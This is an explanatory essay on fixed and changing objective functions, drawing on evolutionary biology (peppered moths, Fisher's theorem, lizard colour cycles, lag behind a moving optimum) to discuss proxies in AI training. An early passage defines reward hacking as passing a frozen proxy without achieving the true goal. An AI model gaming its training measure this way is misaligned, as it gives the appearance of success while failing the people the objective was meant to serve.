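# Evolving fitness functions and fixed objective functions: the risk of optimising a static proxy

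## What does it mean for an objective to be fixed?

An objective function is a rule that gives each candidate a score, and an optimiser is any procedure that searches for candidates with better scores. In satellite navigation, the candidates are routes, the score is the estimated travel time (shorter is better), and the optimiser is the program that compares routes. Developers build most machine-learning systems in much the same way, except that the candidates are settings of millions or billions of adjustable numbers. They usually choose the objective function before training starts and keep it unchanged until training ends.

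Natural selection, like AI training, produces things that look designed, and people often use it to predict how AI systems will behave. The comparison needs care because nobody wrote a scoring function for natural selection, and a colour or habit that it favours in one decade may be a handicap in the next. "Fixed" can also describe three different things: what people want, the measure they use in its place, and the behaviour that happens to score best. Each can stay the same while the others change.

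### The basic terms

A driving test illustrates most of the vocabulary. The public wants new drivers to drive safely for decades, in all weathers. This is the true objective, meaning what the designers or users of a system want, whether or not anyone can write it down. The licensing authority cannot observe decades of driving before it issues a licence, so it relies on a short test. The test score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. The examiner is the evaluator, meaning whatever produces the score. In AI training, the evaluator may be a program that checks answers, a simulation, a language model that applies a written marking scheme (a rubric), or a reward model, which is a model trained to score outputs in place of a human judge.

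A learner driver's habits, such as slowing down before a crossing, make up a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions in different situations. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some of its actions more than others, and the system being trained is called the policy. For a chatbot, the situations are prompts and the actions are answers. A driver who has practised only on dry streets and then meets ice faces a distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases that shaped the policy and the cases it now has to handle.

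Suppose the authority never changes the driving test route, and driving schools drill their pupils on it. The test is then a frozen proxy for safe driving, meaning that nobody revises it while others optimise against it. A pupil who memorises the turns and passes without learning to drive safely has done what AI researchers call reward hacking.

The term "fitness" comes from biology, where it means the expected number of descendants or gene copies that a variant leaves. If short dandelions in a mown lawn leave two surviving seedlings each on average, and tall ones leave one, the short kind has twice the fitness there. Inclusive genetic fitness also counts a variant's effect on relatives, since a worker bee can spread her genes by raising sisters, without laying an egg.

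Biologists measure fitness in different ways. In *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) distinguish absolute fitness (expected surviving offspring over one life cycle), relative fitness (a variant's expected share of the next generation) and the rate at which a lineage grows per unit of time. These measures can disagree. Suppose one variant has a birth rate of 0.2 per week and a death rate of 0.1, and another has rates of 0.4 and 0.2. Each leaves two offspring per lifetime, but the first grows at a rate of 0.1 per week and the second at 0.2. After a disaster has thinned the population, the second variant's share increases. So even "leave descendants" is not a single measure unless we also specify the period over which to count them.

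### The criterion and the favoured trait

A criterion is the rule that decides between candidates, such as "win the game" or "leave descendants". The favoured trait is whatever scores best under that rule at a given time. The peppered moth, a British species with a pale speckled form and a dark form, shows how different the two can be.

Birds eat the moths they can see against the bark. Suppose that in sooty woods a light moth leaves 3 surviving offspring on average and a dark one leaves 4, and that in clean woods the numbers are reversed. In the standard model that Smith and colleagues set out, each variant's share of the next generation is its present share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. If the two forms start with equal shares, the dark share is 0.5 × 4 / 3.5, or 57%, after one generation in sooty woods and 88% after seven. If the woods then become clean, seven more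 generations bring the forms back to equal shares, with the light form still gaining. The favoured colour changes with the woods, but the criterion is survival and reproduction throughout.

These figures are simplified, since they treat each moth as breeding true and ignore limits on food, but they are not far from field estimates. Geneticists express the disadvantage of the less fit form as a selection coefficient, which for 3 against 4 is 0.25. Thompson (2026), in *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug*, cites an estimate of 0.332 in favour of the dark moth during its rise, and a mean of 0.113 against it at 26 British sites during its decline. Soot therefore helped the dark form more than clean air has hurt it.

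For years, critics disputed that birds drive the change, partly because earlier experimenters had pinned dead moths to tree trunks. The geneticist Michael Majerus answered them by releasing 4,864 live moths over six years in a garden near Cambridge, at low density and on the branches where the species normally rests. He counted a moth as eaten if it was missing four hours after sunrise, and he saw birds take about a quarter of those. Majerus died before he could publish. Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed his data in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012) and found that a dark moth's chance of surviving a day was about 91% of a pale moth's, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%. Over the same years, the dark form's share of the local population fell from about 12% to about 1%.

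Walton and Stevens (2018), in *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value*, tested the camouflage itself. They pinned paper moths with pastry bodies to lichen-covered trunks in clean woodland, and after 48 hours the estimated survival was 0.64 for the pale models and 0.43 for the dark ones. Neither experiment covers polluted woodland. Walton and Stevens chose not to paint soot on bark because nobody knows how much of it the trees once carried, so the evidence for polluted woods comes from mid-century moth releases by the biologist Bernard Kettlewell and from the historical rise of the dark form.

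*Fitness and Overfitness* (2025) contains a mathematical version of the same point. An organism's fitness falls as its trait, y, gets further from the best trait for that generation, y*(t). The formula never changes, but the best trait can be different in every generation.

It is easy to mistake a favoured trait for the criterion after the fact. The physicist Tommaso Toffoli gives the example of the cheetah (Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*). Speed was never a condition, although the animal is so fast that evolution seems to have been optimising for it. Any advantage in leaving descendants would have served, and stealth or a different metabolism might have supplied it.

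A game-playing program can also have a fixed objective while its best strategy changes. Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors, gaining a point for each win and losing one for each loss. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly, always playing paper is the best strategy and earns 0.25 points a round. If the opponent catches on and plays scissors half the time instead, paper loses 0.25 points a round and rock earns 0.25, but the objective is still to win. *Modeling Creativity* (2014) includes an evolutionary version, a computer game in which virtual creatures hunt one another and the game itself serves as the score. New random creatures keep arriving, so the competition changes under the same rule for success.

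An adult moth cannot change colour, so the population adjusts only through births and deaths. By contrast, a program whose policy takes the opponent's recent moves as an input can switch tactics mid-match without further training. Its favoured trait is then the whole rule, "play whatever beats their most common move", which stays the same while the tactics change. But how stable a favoured trait looks depends on how broadly one describes it, and the moths' trait also looks stable if described as "match the bark", which was good in both kinds of wood.

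### Three sources of change

The environment can change by itself. Factories blackened the trees and clean-air laws later let the lichen return, but the moths caused neither change. Thompson's own study describes a possible present-day parallel in the meadow spittlebug of northern Minnesota, whose dark forms warm up faster in the sun. Between 1974 and 2021, the mean September temperature rose by 2.7 °C, and the dark forms fell from 22.1% to 14.2% of females. Thompson estimates the dark forms' disadvantage at one to two per cent per generation and notes that the link with warming is an inference.

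The optimiser can also change the cases it meets. Toffoli's example is a crab whose claws become so good at crushing oysters that oysters grow scarce, which makes strong claws less useful. Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a variant's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. Machine learning has many such cases. For example, spammers reword their messages once a filter blocks the old wording. A policy can also change the cases it meets without an adversary, as when a learner driver gains confidence, starts using motorways, and meets problems that never came up in the early lessons.

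Finally, what people want can change. Toffoli's account of natural adaptation covers only the surroundings and the species itself, because natural selection doesn't serve anyone's wants. Breeding does. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) mentions horse breeders who mate the fastest animals, or the smallest. If a stable switches from racehorses to children's ponies, it has replaced its criterion, and last year's best foal is now a poor choice even though neither the foal nor the track has changed.

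Soot and scarce oysters change which trait meets the criterion, while the breeder's change of mind changes the criterion itself. An engineer whose system has started to give disappointing results needs to know which kind of change has happened. If the score still tracks what people want, retraining the system on fresh data about the changed surroundings may be enough. But the engineer can't learn from such data, however much there is, that customers now want something else.

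### A fixed true objective is different from a fixed proxy

A true objective does no harm by staying the same. Chess players want to win, as they did a century ago, and the age of that goal causes no problem for a program that learns from wins and losses. People sometimes object to "fixed objectives" in general without distinguishing true objectives from proxies.

Now suppose the programmer scores the program by the pieces it captures. This works well against beginners, since the side that captures more usually wins. But a stronger opponent offers a piece as bait, and the program takes it and loses the game despite a high score. The true objective was still to win, but captures became a poor measure of it when the opponents changed, and nobody revised the measure. The danger in a fixed objective therefore comes from keeping the proxy fixed.

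A search may need a proxy even when the true objective is as clear as winning. Toffoli gives the example of an engineer who wants a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds solutions from one another, to design a camera. If the score measures only whether a design meets the specification, it gives the search no guidance until the very end of a long process. The engineer therefore has to reward intermediate steps, which requires some idea of what a camera looks like and how one might build it. Those rewards are the engineer's guesses about what leads to a camera, so they are proxies even when the specification is exact.

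In other cases the true objective cannot be measured. Lehman and colleagues describe a designer who wants a stable gait for a legged robot and scores each controller by how far the robot walks before it falls. Distance is a sensible measure, but it is not the same as stability. *Multilevel evolutionary developmental optimization (MEDO)* (2019) describes the same gap in economic terms, as a possible mismatch between an algorithm's fitness function and the engineer's utility function.

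### How "fitness function" came to mean a score written in advance

The idea of evolving solutions in a machine is about as old as the electronic computer. In a 1948 report, which Langdon excerpts in a bibliography of genetic programming, Alan Turing wrote of a "genetical or evolutionary search" for combinations of genes, "the criterion being survival value", which is also the criterion in natural selection. Elsewhere, in a passage that the philosopher Jack Copeland quotes, Turing treated learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies "the teacher (or some other criterion)", a standard that comes from outside the learner.

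John Holland, the American computer scientist who founded the study of genetic algorithms, developed a general theory in the 1960s and early 1970s. According to *The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis* (2008), it centred on an "adaptive plan", a process that draws samples from a set of possible structures and gradually concentrates them in subsets with higher average fitness. Toffoli traces Holland's notion of fitness to the standard picture in evolutionary genetics, which details chromosomes, mutation and crossover but leaves out how the organism grows and deals with its surroundings. A fitness function replaces all of this with a final count of births and deaths. When Holland applied the picture to artificial systems in 1975, programmers could replace the environment with any score they chose.

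In a wood, moths live or die first, and a biologist works out their fitness afterwards. Theorists had already reversed this order in their models before genetic algorithms were developed. Smith and colleagues explain that a typical model assigns a short-term fitness to each genotype and then derives what happens in the long run. Genetic algorithms also assign fitness first, but they base it on what the programmer wants rather than on an estimate of fitness in nature.

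*Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) describes a program that creates a random population of strings, scores each one, uses the scores to select parents, recombines and mutates their offspring, and repeats the process. In the simplest exercise, the score is the number of ones in a binary string, so 10110 scores 3 and 11111 is the best possible answer for as long as the program runs. Vié and colleagues call the selection criterion implicit in nature and explicit in the algorithm, and they compare the fitness function to the reward in reinforcement learning and the loss function in machine learning generally. Richard Dawkins's "weasel" program of 1986, which evolves random letters towards a line of Shakespeare, works the same way. *How Information Evolves* (2026) classes it as supervised optimisation in effect, because the target phrase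 is there from the start.

Some researchers rejected both the borrowed term "fitness function" and the use of one. The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a world of self-copying programs, without any fitness function. In a 1991 passage that appears in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017), he argued that organisms under a predetermined score "are not free to invent their own fitness functions". In such worlds, programs compete for memory and processor time, and those that copy themselves fastest spread. Lehman and colleagues note that these systems have mostly been used to study evolution. Engineers have kept the explicit score. *Genesis* (2026) states that virtually every algorithm in evolutionary computation still assumes one, although biological evolution has none.

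## Does natural selection have an objective function?

Natural selection has no written scoring rule, but it could still behave as if it followed one. Water has no goal, but it always flows downhill, so a map of heights is enough to predict where it will collect. If some quantity rose just as dependably whenever a population evolved, biologists could treat it as selection's objective function. The obvious candidate is the population's average fitness. Geneticists have argued since the 1930s about whether it does rise this dependably, and the answer affects any argument that starts from what evolution "optimised for", including those about AI.

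### Wright's landscape

In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement over hilly ground. Each point on the ground stands for a possible genetic makeup of a population, that is, how common each version (allele) of each gene is. The height at that point is the population's average fitness. Selection pushes the population uphill until it reaches a peak, which may not be the highest. A population on a low peak can't reach a higher one without crossing a valley of lower fitness.

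According to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011), Wright spent decades refining the picture to support his "shifting balance" theory, in which chance changes can carry a small population down into a valley and selection then takes it up a higher hill. The English statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher accepted that such changes happen but thought they mattered much less, and this was their main quarrel.

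The peppered moths fit the picture of selection climbing a fixed hill as long as the woods stay sooty, because the fitness of each form doesn't change. With equal numbers of light moths (3 offspring each) and dark moths (4 each), average fitness is 3.5. It rises to 3.57 in the next generation and keeps rising towards 4 as the dark form takes over.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch points out in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016) that the landscape combines two claims: a population comes to rest only at a peak, and a population not yet at rest moves upwards. Population geneticists have proved both for a simple case in which only one gene matters, mates pair at random, the genotypes (combinations of alleles) differ only in survival, and each genotype's fitness stays the same however common it is. The proof fails without these conditions. In 1964 the statistician Patrick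 Moran built a model with two genes in which average fitness falls over time and evolution stops far from any peak.

When fitness depends on two genes, average fitness can fall from one generation to the next, because offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' genes and may not get the combinations that made their parents successful. Suppose a fungus has a single copy of each gene, and each gene determines whether it has one of two enzymes that are useful only together. Fungi with both enzymes, or with neither, leave 4 offspring, and fungi with only one leave 2. If half the population has both enzymes and half has neither, the average is 4. After one round of random mating, with the two genes shuffling freely, a quarter of the young have only one enzyme, and the average drops to 3.5.

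### Fisher's theorem and Price's reading

Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", published in 1930, equates the rate at which a population's fitness increases with its genetic variance in fitness, a measure of how much its members differ in fitness because of their genes. A variance can't be negative, so the theorem seemed to show that fitness could never fall. Fisher gave it "the supreme position among the biological sciences" and compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. But other geneticists could prove it only for special cases, and in 1941 Fisher himself constructed an example in which the average fitness of an evolving population falls.

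George Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that Fisher had been describing only part of the change in average fitness. Write Q for an allele's frequency and b for its average effect on fitness, and add a dash for the values a moment later. Average fitness is the sum of bQ over all the alleles, and its change splits exactly in two:

Σb′Q′ − ΣbQ = (ΣbQ′ − ΣbQ) + (Σb′Q′ − ΣbQ′)

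The first bracket is the change that would occur if the frequencies changed and the effects stayed the same. This part equals the variance, and Price, following Fisher, attributed it to natural selection. The second bracket comes from changes in the effects, which Fisher attributed to the environment.

For types that breed true, the proof is short. As with the moths, a type's share goes from p to pw/m in a generation, where w is its fitness and m is the average fitness. If each type keeps its old fitness, the new average is Σpw²/m, which is a rise of (Σpw² − m²)/m. The numerator is the variance in fitness, so the selection part of the change equals the variance divided by the average. For the moths in sooty woods, that is 0.25 divided by 3.5, or about 0.07, which accounts for the whole rise from 3.5 to 3.57 because nothing else has changed.

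In a sexual species the theorem uses only the additive variance, which comes from each allele's average effect and excludes the effects of particular combinations. Birch's version divides this variance by average fitness, but Price's does not, because he worked in continuous time and measured fitness as a growth rate.

Fisher used an unusually broad idea of the environment, which included the rest of the population's genes as well as climate, crowding and other species. A change in how common two alleles were therefore also changed the conditions each faced. Price concluded that selection always improves a species for the conditions of an instant earlier. The standard of fitness then changes, and he judged average fitness "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase".

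Fisher saw little of interest in a total that has to stay near zero, since a species whose average growth rate stayed well above zero would overrun the earth and one whose rate stayed below zero would die out. Price, however, thought the shifting standard was a serious defect in the theorem, and he hoped someone would find a deeper definition of fitness with a fixed standard.

### Bushes and trees

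In an invented example with two kinds of plant, a bush growing among bushes leaves 3 offspring, and a tree among bushes leaves 4 because it gets the best light. A bush in the shade of trees leaves only 1. A tree among trees leaves 2, since every plant now has to grow a trunk and none gets more light than its neighbours.

If a share p of the plants are trees and neighbours are a random sample, a bush leaves 3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p offspring on average, and a tree leaves 4(1 − p) + 2p = 4 − 2p. Trees always average one more offspring than bushes, so they spread. The population average is 3 − p, so it falls as trees spread.

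| Share of trees | Offspring per bush | Offspring per tree | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Half | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Almost all | 1 | 2 | 2 |

When half the plants are trees, the variance in fitness is 0.25 and the average is 2.5, so selection alone raises the average by 0.1. In the next generation trees make up 60% of the plants, and the extra shade reduces the offspring of every bush and tree by 0.2. The average therefore drops by 0.1, to 2.4. Fisher's theorem holds in every generation even though average fitness keeps falling. Once every plant is a tree, bushes cannot return, because a bush among the trees would leave 1 offspring to their 2. The population therefore stays at the lowest average fitness possible in this example.

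Birch objects to treating the first part as the change that selection causes. In this example, selection favoured trees and the additional trees cast the shade, so selection caused the loss of 0.2 as well as the gain of 0.1. The biologist Alan Grafen, in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, defends Fisher's term as the expression of a "robust and simple intuition" about what changes in gene frequency do to average fitness. They disagree about what to credit to selection, not about the arithmetic. Under either view, whether the plants end up better off depends partly on the loss from shade.

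Selection does have a direction in this wood, because the share of trees rises in every generation. One could draw a new map that uses that share as its height. The map would be accurate, although moving up it doesn't benefit the plants. A defender of landscapes could do the same for any population that keeps moving in one direction, but not for one that returns to where it started.

### Cycles in lizards and bacteria

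Male side-blotched lizards in California's Coast Range have orange, blue or yellow throats, and males of each colour find mates differently. Orange males have more testosterone and stamina than blue males, can dominate them, and control large territories with many females. Blue males guard their mates closely. Yellow males hold no territory and sneak into other males' territories by passing for females. This works well against orange males, but blue males hunt the intruders down, according to Barry Sinervo's account on his laboratory's website (2001).

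Sinervo and his colleague Curtis Lively could not make sense of their field data on the lizards until one day Sinervo jumped up in a coffee shop and shouted "It's rock-paper-scissors!", as Lively told The New York Times (2026). In *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996), they used the overlap between male and female territories to estimate how many females each kind of male could monopolise among rivals of each colour. They put the estimates into a game theory model, in which each colour could invade a population of the colour it beats and could then be invaded by the third. The model predicted that the three colours would take turns at being common, and in the field their frequencies did rise and fall over six years.

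Suppose selection always moved a population higher on some fixed landscape. The population's height would rise as it went from mostly blue to mostly orange, rise again as yellow took over, and rise again as blue returned. The mostly blue population would then be higher than itself, which is impossible. So no measure of the population's makeup, including average fitness, can rise at every step. One can still draw a landscape for each moment, but it has to change as the mix of lizards changes.

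Six years covers only about one cycle, and the original model was based on the wrong genetics. Biologists had assumed three alleles, one for each colour. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, compared the genomes of 44 orange and 45 blue males and found a single region that separated them, next to a gene involved in making pigments and several hormones and neurotransmitters. All the orange males had two copies of one version, and 42 of the 45 blue males had at least one copy of the other. Most yellow males also carry the blue males' version. Corl and colleagues propose that a male with this version turns yellow if he can't get a territory. Some yellow males turn blue late in the season when a territory becomes vacant.

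The new model explains better than the old one how the lizards survive as a mixed population. In simulations of 100 lizards over 1,000 generations, the old three-allele model lost an allele in 91% of runs. A version of the new two-allele model, in which 40% of the males with the blue version become yellow, lost one in 3% of runs. One variant of the new model cycles every six generations, close to the five years or so seen in the field, while the old model took 44 generations. Other variants settle at a steady mix. If the lizards eventually did the same, the staircase argument would no longer apply to them, because some measure of closeness to the final mix could serve as the height. But there would still be no fixed score for each colour, because orange would have to score more than blue, blue more than yellow, and yellow more than orange.

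Some strains of *E. coli* form a similar cycle. One makes a toxin that kills sensitive strains, and another resists it. The sensitive bacteria outgrow the resistant ones because resistance slows growth, and the resistant ones outgrow the toxin producers because making the toxin slows growth more. Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew all three together for *Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock-paper-scissors* (2002). In shaken flasks, where any cell could meet any other, the producers eliminated the sensitive strain and the resistant strain then displaced the producers. On undisturbed plates, where cells met only their neighbours, all three persisted. The resistant strain was the last one left in the flasks, even though the sensitive strain would have outgrown it.

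### Evolution in an unchanging flask

The lizards live outdoors, where climate may also affect which colour is common. In 1988, the American biologist Richard Lenski began the longest-running test of what selection does when external conditions stay the same. He founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestral strain and gave them all the same broth, with a small amount of glucose. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the next transfer, which takes between six and seven generations. The laboratory also freezes samples at regular intervals. Frozen bacteria revive when thawed, so the researchers can make descendants compete with their ancestor and take the ratio of their growth rates as relative fitness.

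Measured this way, fitness rose quickly in the first few thousand generations and then more and more slowly. By generation 50,000, the descendants grew about 1.7 times as fast as the ancestor when the two competed. In a 2013 paper, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski found that a power law, a curve that flattens but has no upper limit, fitted the data from those 50,000 generations better than a curve that levels off at a maximum. This is good evidence for something like hill-climbing, because all twelve populations have improved relative to the same ancestor while conditions in the flask stayed the same.

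Even so, the bacteria within a population did not all evolve in the same direction. In one population, two lineages with different colony sizes have coexisted since about generation 6,000. Daniel Rozen and Lenski reported in 2000 that each lineage spreads when it is rare. One grows faster on glucose, and the other does better on the waste products that the first releases. Benjamin Good and colleagues (2017) sequenced the populations through 60,000 generations and found separate lineages coexisting for long periods in at least nine of the twelve.

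No fixed pair of scores could produce this result. If the glucose specialist scored higher, it would have driven out the other lineage, and if it scored lower, it would have disappeared. The researchers kept the broth recipe constant, but after a few hours of growth the broth also contains the bacteria's waste, and its composition depends on which bacteria are common. Comparison with the ancestor still measures real progress, but it can't predict which of two living lineages will gain on the other at a given time.

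### Do organisms maximise their fitness?

When most researchers in animal behaviour speak of maximising, they mean that an individual acts as if it were trying to spread its genes as widely as possible, not that the population maximises its average fitness. They then ask which of the behaviours open to the individual would spread its genes most widely. The individual needn't be able to think. The wood full of trees is consistent with this view, because growing tall is the best that any plant can do given what its neighbours are doing. Game theorists call such a state a Nash equilibrium.

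Richard Dawkins, who popularised the gene-centred view of evolution in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), defends talk of aims as a shorthand that biologists must be able to translate into statements about which genes become more common. Grafen has tried to provide that translation. As Birch describes the project, Grafen proves links between the mathematics of gene frequencies and that of optimal choice. If every individual already has the best feasible trait, no feasible variant would be favoured over it. If individuals differ in fitness, every gene changes in frequency according to how strongly it is associated with fitness. When relatives affect one another, the links hold for inclusive fitness rather than for an individual's own offspring.

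The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that sperm and eggs carry a fair sample of the parents' genes, and that fitness doesn't depend on how common a trait is. Andy Gardner and John Welch suggest dropping the last assumption by counting everyone else's traits as part of the environment. This works for bushes, trees and lizards, but then the best trait in one generation may not be the best in the next.

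Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they establish maximisation. His main counterexample is sickle-cell anaemia. Suppose that, in a malarial region, people with one copy of the sickle allele have a fitness of 1 because it protects them from malaria, people with no copy have 0.9, and people with two copies, who have the disease, have 0.2. Selection holds the sickle allele at one in nine copies of the gene. At that point, 20% of people have the protection without the disease, 79% have no protection and 1% are ill. The population's average fitness is at its peak of 0.91, yet most of its members lack the best available trait. The reverse was true of the trees. A population consisting only of protected carriers would not stay that way, since a quarter of their children would inherit no copy and a quarter would inherit two.

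Grafen himself points out such cases and concedes that they may cast doubt on the value of his links. He argues that we should still expect something close to maximisation unless special circumstances prevent it. The biologist Peter Hammerstein gives a fuller reply, comparing an evolving population to a streetcar. It may stop for a while at points that depend on genetic detail, as with the sickle allele, but sooner or later a mutation gets it moving again, such as one that protects against malaria without causing anaemia. It stops for good only at a state that no feasible mutant can improve on. Birch finds this reasonable, but says the population will reach that state only if the environment stays the same for long enough and suitable mutations arise.

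The geneticist Richard Lewontin doubted that evolution has a fixed destination. In *Adaptation* (1978), Lewontin argued that calling a trait a solution implies that the problem existed first. But there are endlessly many possible ways of life that no species follows. No snake eats grass, and nothing in the landscape makes eating grass a problem for snakes to solve. Organisms also change their surroundings. *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (1983) gives the example of white pines in New England, which cast such dense shade that their own seedlings can't grow beneath them and hardwoods take over. On a much larger scale, living things produced the oxygen-rich atmosphere to which land animals must now be adapted.

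Lewontin also had evidence from fossils. If selection steadily improved the fit between organisms and a fixed world, groups that had already lasted a long time should be less likely to go extinct. The palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen found instead that, within a given class of animals, old groups are about as likely to go extinct as young ones. This pattern would arise if species have to keep adapting just to hold their place, but also if most extinctions come from catastrophes that no adaptation could prevent. The fossils therefore support Lewontin less firmly than the pines do.

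The best reply to Lewontin is that some problems seem to exist before their solutions. Insects, birds and bats evolved wings independently, from different parts of the body, and Australia's marsupials include close counterparts of wolves and moles. *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* acknowledges that these resemblances are a difficulty, but notes that Australia has no marsupial whales or bats. Dawkins offers another reply in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). He treats a beaver's dam as an effect of the beaver's genes, just as its tail is, so an organism's changes to its surroundings are among the traits that selection acts on. This works well for a dam that benefits its builders, but less well for shade or bacterial waste, which affect rivals and relatives alike.

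None of the replies restores a quantity that selection increases in every population. The philosopher Samir Okasha reaches a similar conclusion in *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, a chapter of his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. He argues that populations move uphill on the adaptive landscape only under particular conditions, and even then don't usually take the steepest path, so it is misleading to liken selection to an agent choosing with a goal in mind. Yet well-adapted organisms are everywhere. This is hard to explain because, as the philosopher of biology Bourrat points out, frequency-dependent selection is common in nature and is one of the main things that can stop selection from producing adaptation.

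Birch proposes that biologists start from a trait that is demonstrably close to the best feasible one and ask what must have been true for it to evolve, rather than assume that selection maximises fitness and deduce what organisms must be like. The pressures on the trait probably held steady for a long time, and the genetics can't have prevented it from evolving. Both are hypotheses about the past that further evidence could contradict. The method may well identify a long period of selection in one direction on a bird's wing, but it can't be applied to the lizards' throats, because no colour is best for longer than a few years.

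## How closely can selection or learning follow a moving target?

When the best value of a trait keeps moving, a population evolving towards it lags behind, and so does a machine-learning system whose training target keeps changing. The lag depends on how fast the target moves and how much of the gap the population or system closes at each step. In the simplest models, the same formula gives the lag in both cases.

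### A peak that moves

Wright's landscape has fixed peaks and valleys. In 2007 the physicists Ville Mustonen and Michael Lässig described fitness seascapes, in which the peaks and valleys shift over time. For example, antibiotic resistance may raise the fitness of bacteria in a patient during treatment and lower it afterwards, because resistance often slows growth.

The simplest seascape has one peak that moves at a steady speed. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande analysed this case in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch extended the analysis in 1995. Suppose the climate is warming and the best date for a plant to flower gets earlier with every generation. Plants flower on different dates, partly because of their genes and partly because of soil and shade. The further a plant flowers from the best date, the fewer offspring it leaves.

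Bürger and Krall (2004), in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*, give an individual with trait value P a fitness of exp(−(P − θ)²/2ω²), where θ is the best value and a larger ω means a broader peak. They choose units in which the variance from non-genetic causes, here soil and shade, is 1. In each generation, the population's average closes a fraction s of its gap to the best value:

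s = V_G / (V_G + V_S)

Here V_G is the genetic variance in flowering date, not in fitness, and V_S = ω² + 1 is the width of selection. If V_G is 1 and V_S is 20, then s is 1/21, so each generation closes about 5% of the gap.

If the best date jumped once and then stayed put, the plants would halve the gap in about 14 generations and eventually close it. If it moves by k in every generation, a gap of L becomes

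L′ = (1 − s)L + k

When the gap L is small, it grows, because the target moves further than selection can make up. Selection makes up more ground as the gap grows, until the amount it makes up, sL, equals the distance the target moves, k. The gap then stays at L = k/s, which biologists call the lag.

In this example, a population with that lag has an average fitness of exp(−L²/42) relative to one centred on the best date, where 42 is twice the sum of V_G and V_S. The last column assumes that a centred population leaves 2 offspring per plant.

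| Movement per generation (k) | Lag (k/s) | Relative fitness | Offspring per plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.66 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 0.39 | 0.8 |

The lag behind a moving target is proportional to the target's speed, but the loss of fitness grows much faster than the lag. *Effective decoupling of mutations and the resulting loss of biodiversity* (2025) finds the same pattern in a large asexual population, whose mean fitness falls exponentially with the square of the target's speed.

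Once the lag has settled, the population changes at exactly the speed of its target. A botanist who recorded only flowering dates would see them advance in step with the climate whether the plants were 2.1 or 6.3 units late. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, give a similar warning about field studies, because biologists seldom know where the optimum is. A population may even fall further behind while changing at a steady pace. *Polygenic adaptation in changing environments* (2018) derives a constant lag from a simplified model, but in its full model the lag keeps growing.

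### The fastest change a population can survive

In the table, the population still grows at k = 0.2 and shrinks at 0.3. Growth turns to decline where relative fitness is one half, at a lag of 5.4 and a k of about 0.26. Biologists call this value of k the critical rate of environmental change. If even a perfectly timed plant can leave at most 2 offspring, the critical rate is slightly lower, about 0.25, because many plants in a centred population still flower a little early or late.

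A large population can survive a sudden change that makes it shrink for a while, because the target then stays put and the population can catch up. If the target keeps moving, the population can't recover this way. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, explain that extinction usually follows quickly once the target exceeds the critical rate, since a shrinking population loses genetic variance and so adapts even more slowly. The decline starts because every individual, including the best adapted, is too far from the peak, not because the population lacks variation.

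Halving the genetic variance in the example lowers the critical rate from 0.26 to 0.13. More lenient selection also lowers it. With a width of 100 instead of 20, plants can miss the best date by more before they suffer, but the population closes only 1% of the gap per generation, and the critical rate is about 0.12. According to Kopp and Matuszewski, a population can cope with the fastest change when selection is strong but not too strong. Very strong selection also kills many individuals that miss the optimum by chance.

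Biologists measure the speed of evolution in haldanes, where one haldane is a change of one standard deviation of the trait per generation. Kopp and Matuszewski think it unlikely that genetic change often exceeds 0.1 haldanes for more than a few generations. The critical rate of 0.26 in the example equals 0.18 haldanes, which is high because half of the variation among the plants is genetic.

Pagel and colleagues put the limit lower, concluding that most species can sustain no more than 0.02 to 0.04 haldanes. They simulated about 120,000 populations, using field data to set characteristics such as heritability and the supply of new mutations. Only 5% kept up with the environment for 240,000 generations, and those had about twice as much new variation from mutation as the rest. In 37 field studies of how species have changed the timing of events such as breeding as the climate warms, the rates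 were already towards the upper end of what the simulations suggest is sustainable.

Experimenters have pushed traits much faster than this. Pagel and colleagues cite fruit flies whose bristle numbers rose by about 0.2 standard deviations per generation for 75 to 90 generations. But such experiments typically remove 80–95% of each generation and then restore the population to its original size, whereas in the wild the deaths reduce the population. The biologists Peter and Rosemary Grant documented a drought in the Galápagos during which the average beak size of Darwin's finches rose by 0.66 standard deviations and 85% of the birds died. The finches adapted quickly, but a few more such years could have wiped them out.

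Organisms can also adjust during their own lives, which biologists call phenotypic plasticity. Many plants flower earlier in a warm spring without any genetic change. If plasticity covers half of the target's movement of 0.3 in the example, selection has to follow the other 0.15. The lag falls from 6.3 to about 3.2, and relative fitness rises from 0.39 to 0.79. But the plants need a reliable cue, and responding strongly to an unreliable one does harm.

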